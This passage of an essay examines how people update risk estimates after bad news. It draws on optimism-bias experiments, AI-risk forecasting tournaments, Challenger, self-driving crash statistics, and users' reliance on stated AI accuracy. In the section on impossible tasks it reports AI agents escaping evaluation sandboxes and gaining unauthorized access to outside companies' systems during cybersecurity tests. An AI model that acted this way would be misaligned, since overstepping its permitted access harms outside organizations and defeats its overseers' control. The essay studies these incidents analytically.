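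A more convincing method is to calculate the rational answer for every trial and compare it with the participant's answer. When Garrett and Sharot did this for their 32 participants, they found that people strayed further from the rational answer after bad news than after good news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux designed an experiment around this comparison. They invented the base rates so that good and bad news differed from participants' expectations by almost the same amount on average (13.5 and 13.9 points). Their 27 participants moved 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad. Under Bayes' rule they should have moved 11.0 and 12.0, so they made about 68% of the rational move after good news and 54% after bad.

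This makes it hard to explain the gap by arithmetic alone, but it doesn't prove that wishful thinking caused it. The calculation assumes that participants fully believed the figures. The base rates averaged 59% for bad news and 34% for good news, and people may have more reason to doubt a figure that implies most people will suffer a given misfortune. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux excluded one participant who realized that the base rates were false, but others could have doubted some of the rates without suspecting deception.

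Participants probably weren't using anything like Bayes' rule, because a simpler model fitted their answers better. In that model, people change their estimate by a fraction of the gap between it and the figure they were shown, and the fraction is larger for good news than for bad. The model also allows the fraction to be smaller for people who think they are less like the average person.

Shah and colleagues were also suspicious because, when they asked about pleasant events, people changed their estimates more after bad news than after good news, which a general preference for good news would not predict. Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the choice of events, most of which had base rates below 50%. When most base rates are low, people can overestimate them by much more than they can underestimate them, so they have more room to revise down than up. Garrett and Sharot simulated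 people who picked a first estimate at random between 0 and 100%, then a second at random between the first and the base rate. With Shah and colleagues' base rates, the simulated people looked pessimistic about pleasant events and optimistic about unpleasant ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. With base rates centered on 50%, a false bias appeared only 5% of the time.

Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, with base rates centered on 50%, and found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, for pleasant and unpleasant events alike. Their simulation reasonably explains the reversed result, but it also shows how easily the task can make people falsely appear optimistic about rare dangers. Researchers who used the task with AI failure rates, which are often well below 1%, would need great care to avoid this.

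Burton and colleagues (2022) asked people about events that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant and still found what looked like biased updating, which a preference for good news can't explain.

### A pandemic and a warming climate

Even if the asymmetry is real, it may depend on circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 123 people who did the task in France at different times. The 30 tested in October 2019 changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and so did the 28 tested in June 2022, after the state of emergency had ended. The 65 tested during the emergency showed no such bias.

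The change during the pandemic came mainly from people responding less to good news, while their response to bad news did not change reliably. A group can therefore weigh good and bad news more evenly without becoming more responsive to bad news. The same could happen in a company after a serious accident, if engineers stopped trusting reassuring test results but went on discounting alarming ones.

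Climate projections are a closer parallel to forecasts about AI because they describe shared dangers. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) gave German participants 20 scenarios of climate damage. Participants estimated how likely each one was, saw the scientific projection and estimated again. The researchers divided each update by the estimation error, so a 2-point update after a 10-point error counted the same as a 4-point update after a 20-point error.

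In a first study of 109 people, 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad, and the average difference was not statistically significant. In a second study of 604 people, 47% favored good news and 33% favored bad. The average difference was significant, but at 0.16 standard deviations it was too small to help much in predicting how any particular person will respond. People in the second study who favored good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behavior four weeks later, but their bias explained only about an additional one percentage point of the variance in that behavior.

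Kube and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias toward good news. Halfway through the task, they showed each participant one of four sets of video clips, chosen at random. One set explained common errors in judging risk and included part of a talk by Sharot on the bias. The control group watched a scene from the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*. The bias shrank in the second half of the task, but no set of clips reduced it significantly more than the football film did. A short lesson on optimism bias may therefore do little to reduce it in a product team.

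In ordinary times, people probably give somewhat less weight to bad news about their own risks than to good news. Several research groups have found this asymmetry, and it has persisted under some of the better controls. But it is small, it weakened in a pandemic, and for shared dangers it is barely detectable in these studies. Burton and colleagues' result also casts doubt on whether wishful thinking fully explains it. People in these experiments still responded to bad news, and those in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's experiment changed their estimates by more than half as much as Bayes' rule required.

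### Forecasting an AI catastrophe

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who uses past technologies as the reference class will put the risk from AI very low. In this case, the people alarmed about AI may be the ones who discount the base rate, because they think AI is too different from earlier technologies for the record to apply. They may be right, but they need to justify discounting it as much as a developer who dismisses a failure rate does.

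In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether people with opposing views would converge if they had good reasons to listen to each other. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October, for experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

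Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports minimal convergence between experts and superforecasters. It gives the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreed estimates.

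Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at 38 that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters more so. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks:

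| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

By Bayes' rule, someone who couldn't decide which group understood AI progress better should now lean toward the experts. On the MMLU result alone, the odds shift in their favor by a factor of about 3.5 (25 divided by 7.2). We can't multiply the three factors together, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will tend to be wrong on all three tests. The results are much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can expect AI to advance quickly and still expect people to control it.

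### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, all of them experts in relevant fields. The names of the concerned participants came from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people work on AI risk.

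Over eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
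|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

If nobody wants a catastrophe, the skeptics' low estimate was good news for the concerned group, and the concerned group's high estimate was bad news for the skeptics. The two groups' estimates were about 25 points apart. The concerned group moved 5 points and the skeptics moved 0.02, which would look like a very strong preference for good news if scored like the belief update task.

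But percentage points are a poor measure of movement near zero. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth. On this scale, both groups moved by similar, small amounts. With only 11 people in each group, one or two changing their minds could noticeably shift the median.

Not all of the movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have lowered their estimates even if they hadn't met any skeptics.

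### Why they barely converged

The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the two groups had failed to listen to each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as half the population dying because of AI or very low human well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

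Much of the disagreement was about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

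This seems very little for one of the best questions they could find, but the arithmetic of belief limits what one question can do. If a person's estimates are consistent, their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. FRI gives the example of a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. The skeptic thinks that a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would go to 3.37% if it did and 0.41% if it didn't:

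0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The warning would more than triple this skeptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20%, because the starting estimate was so low. Someone more concerned about the risk might mistake this for stubbornness.

The two groups started from different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics argued that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. Both arguments rely on base rates, but the first draws them from past change and the second from encounters between species.

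*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern when it used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligent AI can't be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

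Beliefs of this kind can still be motivated. The symmetry test from the discussion of motivated discounting applies to both sides. The skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. If that is a general rule for them, they should be just as wary of a many-step argument that companies, governments and markets will correct each problem in time. If a concerned participant sets aside the long record of technologies that didn't kill everyone on the grounds that AI is unlike any of them, they should ask whether AI is also unlike an invading species.

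FRI's project did not test for this, because it neither varied what participants stood to gain from a high or low estimate nor gave them equally strong evidence in both directions. Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. FRI thinks this is probably because a change of mind by someone they trust would suggest that new evidence had appeared, but a wish to agree with friends and colleagues would produce the same answer. Superforecasters and people in the effective altruism community both have peers whose respect they could lose.

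The lack of movement isn't unique to AI either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, which asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. People who have thought about a question for years have usually heard the main objections, so hearing them again should not change their minds much.

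### What AI researchers know and what they believe

The forecasting projects involved few people, many of whom did not work on AI. Surveys reach far more AI researchers but reveal less about how any of them would respond to a new figure. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in the summer of 2024 for their single greatest worry and analyzed 3,718 answers. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. They criticize surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because a single number hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The criticism is fair, but a person's greatest worry doesn't reveal their probabilities either. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

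Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied whether AI experts who know less about safety research are also less concerned. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, for a total of 111. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. They rated their familiarity with several ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

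Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

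Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the data also fit other explanations. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Some skeptics may have looked into the subject, found the arguments weak and stopped reading before they learned the terms. The correlation is also modest. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how strongly people agreed.

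Recruitment could have produced part of the pattern. The sample included fewer than a dozen AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even a small group that knows all the terms and is very worried can create a correlation between knowledge and worry across the whole sample.

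These findings are not evidence that people's motives shape their beliefs about risk. If Field is right about unfamiliarity, that is an alternative explanation to motivated discounting, because people can't discount an argument they have never heard. The slightly higher figure for industry would be expected if salaries influenced beliefs, but also if worried researchers avoided industry jobs, or if engineers who watch models fail every day found it hard to imagine them taking over. With fewer than twenty industry respondents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

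Field's survey also included a small experiment, which comes closer to measuring changes in belief than the correlations do. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated some of the statements again. Three of the texts, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

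Field thinks people may have been defensive. The experiment was too small to tell, since only 87 respondents reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and a few minutes' reading rarely changes an expert's mind that much. The texts also offered arguments and stories rather than a failure rate that respondents could compare with their own estimate. No published experiment appears to have given developers an unfavorable risk figure about a system they built and recorded their estimates before and after.

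## The objection that a figure does not apply to one's own system

A company can accept that a published failure rate is accurate and still object that it does not apply to its own system. This is probably the most common response to an unfavorable figure, and it is often right. But any two systems differ in some way, so a company that wants to dismiss a figure can always point to a difference.

Suppose researchers report that AI triage programs miss 4% of heart attacks, and a hospital that is about to install one answers that its nurses will review every decision. Its argument runs:

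1. The 4% comes from a class of hospitals, C.
2. Our hospital differs from C in a feature, F: nurses review the program's decisions.
3. F lowers the risk.
4. So 4% overstates our risk.

To determine C, the hospital has to find out which patients, program versions and working practices the researchers included. If they counted only the heart attacks that both the program and a nurse missed, the 4% already accounts for nurse review and the objection fails.

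The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose nurse review halves the number of misses, but half the patients in the study already had it. The published rate of 4% is then an average of about 5.3% without review and 2.7% with it. The hospital can therefore reduce the published figure by a third for its nurse review, not by half.

To show that nurse review lowers the risk, the hospital needs to compare similar patients with and without it. Usually the objector has only a plausible reason why review would lower the risk, and there may be an equally plausible reason why it would not. For example, nurses who have watched a program get hundreds of cases right may stop checking it carefully.

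Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The hospital's patients might be older than those in the study, and older people more often have heart attacks without chest pain, which are easier to miss. The argument works only if nothing else about the hospital raises the risk by as much as F lowers it, and people who make the objection rarely look for differences that raise the risk.

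### Choosing the class

The hospital could compare itself with all hospitals, with large ones, or with those that bought the same program, and each class would probably give a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but statistics become less reliable as a class gets narrower. Suppose the study covered 10,000 heart attacks, of which only 20 happened in hospitals of the same size with the same program and nurse review, and those hospitals missed none of the 20. The 95% upper limit on their true miss rate is still about 14%, so even the most similar cases available can't rule out a rate three times the published one.

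The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished an inside view, which predicts from the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which predicts from the record of similar cases. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls putting together a team to write a school textbook. The members estimated that they would finish in about two years, but the book took eight. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done and how this one compared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average.

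Fox had known the base rate all along, but his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team had overlooked the outside view, rather than considered and rejected it.

Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and adjusting it for whatever is special about the case, by an amount that depends on how good the evidence is. The triage hospital would start at 4% and justify each reduction. Someone still has to choose the reference class for the base rate, and the forecasters of AI catastrophe disagreed about that choice.

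### The Shuttle's solid rockets

In January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel rockets. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

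The people in this case did not work on AI, but Feynman recorded the steps by which they got from a bad historical failure rate to a reassuring one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, got the historical rate by studying all previous rocket flights.

| Chance of failure | Reason for the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 per rocket | Starting point | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
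| 1 in 50 per rocket | Leave out the first few flights of new designs | Engineers find and fix design errors in those flights |
| 1 in 100 per rocket | Choose parts and inspect them with special care | A judgment about what "might be achieved" |
| 1 in 100,000 for the whole shuttle | The shuttle carries people | None that bears on the size of the change |

Leaving out the early flights is reasonable, although the appendix gives no separate count for mature rockets. Feynman had better evidence for a similar adjustment to the failure rate of the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. If they had not improved, the chance of three or fewer failures falling in the second half would have been only about 1%.

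He still guessed that at least one new surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds of operation, which at 500 seconds per mission meant a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. Known but unsolved problems would add to that. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the total at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000, but Rocketdyne's estimate shows that some engineers were optimistic too.

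NASA officials objected that Ullian's record for solid rockets came from unmanned flights, whereas for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A crew gives engineers a reason to take more care, but Feynman's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of failure already allowed for special care. The officials were claiming that the risk was at least a thousand times lower than that.

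They could not have learned this from crewed flights. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 12% per flight. Counting the roughly 30 launches in NASA's earlier crewed programs as equally relevant successes lowers the limit only to about 5%. Feynman also found it inconsistent that the officials cited the historical success of crewed missions to justify preferring "engineering judgment" to historical failure rates.

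NASA officials also treated damage on an earlier shuttle flight as evidence of a safety margin. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the solid rockets, and hot gas had eroded one to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all. The erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could be three times worse on the next one.

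NASA redefined failure for the turbine blades in the main engines. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA counted only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew they did.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all, with two solid rockets each time, and only one of the 270 rockets failed, on Challenger. A single failure gives a very uncertain rate, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 11,000, and NASA redesigned the joint after the accident. But the interval excludes both the original 1 in 25 and the managers' 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's rockets were better than earlier ones, so people were right to lower the historical rate, but the managers lowered it much further than their evidence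 allowed.

### Teslas and Waymos

Critics raise a similar objection when companies publish favorable figures, saying that the comparison group is wrong. In quarterly reports that began in 2018, Tesla gave the number of miles its cars drove per crash with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. It compared this with the much lower figure for all vehicles in the United States. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The national average also includes older cars, a different mix of drivers and crashes of different severity.

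An invented example shows how misleading the mix of roads can be:

| | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on highways | All crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Assisted drivers | 1.1 | 4.4 | 90% | 1.4 |

Assisted drivers crash 10% more often than other drivers on both kinds of road, yet their overall rate is about half as high.

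Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, estimated the size of this effect in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023). By Tesla's figures, its cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot than with only their basic safety features. After Goodall adjusted for highway use, the difference was 10%. He could not properly compare Tesla's cars with the general public's because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would have raised their reported crash rates by a further 11%.

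Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tries to compare its cars with human driving in similar conditions. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They took human crash rates from the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drove most. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

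Outsiders can check part of the data in Waymo's study because the company has to report its crashes to the federal government, though they still have reason to be wary of a company's study of its own product. The matching also avoids the most obvious objections to Tesla's comparison, but the human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a passenger can't learn from the study whether Waymo is safer than a sober professional. The study also provides little evidence about fatal crashes, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, and even human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in the 56.7 million miles it covers.

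In both cases, developers were presenting evidence about their own AI products. The cases show how much the choice of class matters, but not what anyone at either company privately believed about the risk.

### What an impossible task excuses

Anthropic explained the 1.5% escape rate that Mills reported by saying that Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete the test tasks without leaving its sandbox. Read as an objection to using the figure elsewhere, this explanation has the same form as the hospital's argument. The figure comes from tasks that a model can't finish within the rules, but most tasks in ordinary use don't require an escape. An agent that can finish a task within the rules presumably has less reason to look for a way around them.

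But the argument doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, which depends on two further numbers. Let s be the share of ordinary sessions in which the agent can't finish without leaving the sandbox, and r the rate of escape attempts in all the others:

overall rate = s × 1.5% + (1 − s) × r

If s is 2% and r is zero, the overall rate is 0.03%, or 300 attempts per million sessions. This calculation also assumes the 1.5% rate holds for impossible tasks that users set by accident, which might be more or less tempting than those in the test. Anyone who says the ordinary rate is negligible therefore needs evidence about both s and r.

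A model can leave its sandbox even when its task is possible. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports a later Anthropic evaluation that used routine tasks in deliberately tempting conditions. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The conditions were too different for a direct comparison with the 1.5%, and they were not ordinary use. But the result makes it harder to assume that r is close to zero merely because the work is routine.

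Anthropic makes a similar argument about real incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The report describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and points out that its released models have safeguards that these tests lacked.

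Both differences are real, and each would plausibly lower the risk, but it is unclear by how much. Ordinary users can also misconfigure a system or give an agent false information about it, so part of what went wrong could happen outside a test.

Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how much the choice of reference class can change a rate. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the first.

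The lower rate isn't evidence that Claude is safer than the first scan suggested. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave Claude little opportunity for this kind of break-in. Even one in 47,000 is hard to interpret. BTW Media warned against treating the first scan's result as a general failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

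In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. It did not treat the differences between tests and ordinary use as a complete answer. Even an incident that is unlikely to recur in ordinary use can provide evidence about the model.

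According to Mills's sources, some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company during a cybersecurity test, as a one-off. They expect later disclosures to be less severe because OpenAI has improved its controls, the test was unusual, and it involved an unreleased model. The improved controls would be a good reason to expect this if they work, but the model's being unreleased is a poor reason, since every new model is unreleased while its developer is testing it.

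### Matching old incidents to new products

Most of these arguments are about rates, but product teams often have only a list of past failures and have to decide which could happen to them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that helps teams decide, using 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new technology products.

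GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. RiskLens scores each incident by adding a weight for every feature it shares with the product, plus a term for how similar their written descriptions are. It then shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents and scenarios of how something similar might happen with the product.

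The most relevant incident can come from an unrelated business. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account information. A search based only on text similarity suggested a dispute about the images Adobe used to train an image generator. The chatbot incident is more useful to the wallet's developers because the wallet also holds private information that could leak to other users.

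Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on 50 products. GPT-4o rated its suggestions above those of the text search in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%), but the researchers had also trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance ratings. In a check of 50 comparisons, the choices of a human rater on the research team matched GPT-4o's in 86% of them. The results therefore show that RiskLens finds incidents that look relevant, mostly to the same language model, but not that the products went on to fail in those ways. Without a count of uses, RiskLens also can't calculate how often they would.

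The researchers also asked 21 people to use RiskLens. The participants were graduate students and researchers, not product teams, though all had recent experience with AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a plan for assessing its risks, looked at the suggested incidents and then revised the plan.

Participants thought an incident was relevant if the conditions that caused it also existed in their product. They asked what data the system collected and how, who could see it, and which safeguards were in place. They also considered whether the failure could affect vulnerable people and what the law was in the country concerned. Some wanted to know how a fault would spread and what it would cost to prevent. Incident descriptions were more useful if they explained exactly what had gone wrong.

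One participant said that if a company already had its users' informed consent, a privacy incident "wouldn't really apply to this context". The hospital made the same argument, citing nurse review instead of consent. The participant also noted that consent shifts as a product changes, so a difference that exempts one version of a system may not exempt the next.

Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on these comments, including whether safeguards were present. They warn that recording that a safeguard is present doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure. For example, a consent form doesn't stop an account from displaying another customer's messages.

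After using RiskLens, participants rated their plans higher on all 11 of the researchers' measures. There was no control group, so they might have improved their plans as much by thinking about them a second time. One participant said that the incidents had turned a "gut feeling" into a decision that felt "more defensible". That could mean better reasoning, or only better support for the same opinion. In the study, no participant was defending a product for which they answered to customers or investors, so the results can't show how a developer with something to lose would choose among the same incidents.

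### When the exemption was named

The claim that a figure does not apply to one's own system is more likely to be reasonable, rather than just convenient, if the people making it named the feature that supposedly exempts their system before they knew the figure, and if they would also use that feature to reject a favorable figure.

A feature named before the result is known can't have been picked to explain it away. Anthropic passes this test, because the need to escape was part of the tests' design and the company presumably knew about it before Claude Opus 5.5 took the tests. Waymo also passes, because its researchers published methods for building human benchmarks before the company had driven most of the 56.7 million miles. NASA's "safety factor of three" fails, because nobody could have claimed it until an O-ring had already eroded in a way its designers had not intended.

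NASA also fails on the other question, since its officials set aside the record of rocket failures while relying on the record of crewed successes. The answer is harder to work out for Claude Opus 5.5. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*, an Italian news report, says that in about 2,000 test scenarios the model tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The article concludes that the model is very unlikely to escape and attack real companies. These may not be the tests that produced the 1.5% figure, but they are also tests rather than ordinary use. Anyone who says a bad test result doesn't apply to ordinary use needs a reason why this good one does.

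An artificial test may be a poor guide to how often models do something in ordinary use and still show which of two models does it more. Someone who doubts the test's rates can therefore still accept the 85% as a sign of progress, but must then accept unfavorable comparisons as signs of the opposite. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated.

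Answering these two questions does not show whether an exemption is correct. People often notice a real difference only because a bad figure made them look for one. A hospital that first thinks of nurse review after reading about the 4% may well be right that it helps, and it can find out by comparing missed heart attacks with and without review. Until then, it has reason to hope for a lower rate but no figure to replace the 4%.

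## Users who are told or shown how often an AI is wrong

A hospital that buys a triage program has to decide what the published miss rate implies for its own patients, while a nurse who uses the program has the narrower problem of deciding whether to do what it recommends for each patient. Researchers call acting on a system's output "reliance" and acting on it when it is wrong "overreliance". A user who takes an error rate seriously should rely on the system less when the rate is high, particularly in cases where the system is wrong.

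People can learn how often an AI is wrong from a stated error rate, from a general warning that it makes mistakes, or from using it. Experimenters have tested all three on students and on volunteers recruited online. The participants were users of AI rather than developers, and few had any reason to care whether the AI was good, so the results mostly show how people respond to an error rate when wishful thinking has little influence.

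### A stated number

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model whose accuracy the researchers stated. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants then observed affected their trust in the model, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure.

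*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared people who knew an AI's accuracy with people who didn't. The researchers gave 545 Americans transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each one and could switch to it. The researchers chose the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were right, and told about half the participants how many were right. Participants earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

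| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best. On average, they expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. The disclosed accuracy was lower than that for two of the groups and about the same for the third, and only the first two groups relied on the AI significantly less.

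The figure was also unusually hard to explain away, because it described the same five transcripts that the participant had just read. Nobody could object that it came from different kinds of cases. People still switched in 14% of transcripts, even though they knew the AI had been right only once in five, which is worse than choosing a contestant at random. That means the average participant trusted this AI only 0.7 times across the five transcripts. They may have thought they could tell which guess was the good one.

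It is less clear that disclosure gave people better answers. Without disclosure, participants who used the worst AI scored about five percentage points below the accuracy they had reached on their own. With disclosure, their accuracy did not fall, so it apparently stopped people from making their answers worse. But the informed group happened to start lower, and it finished with 25% of its answers right, compared with 26% for the uninformed group.

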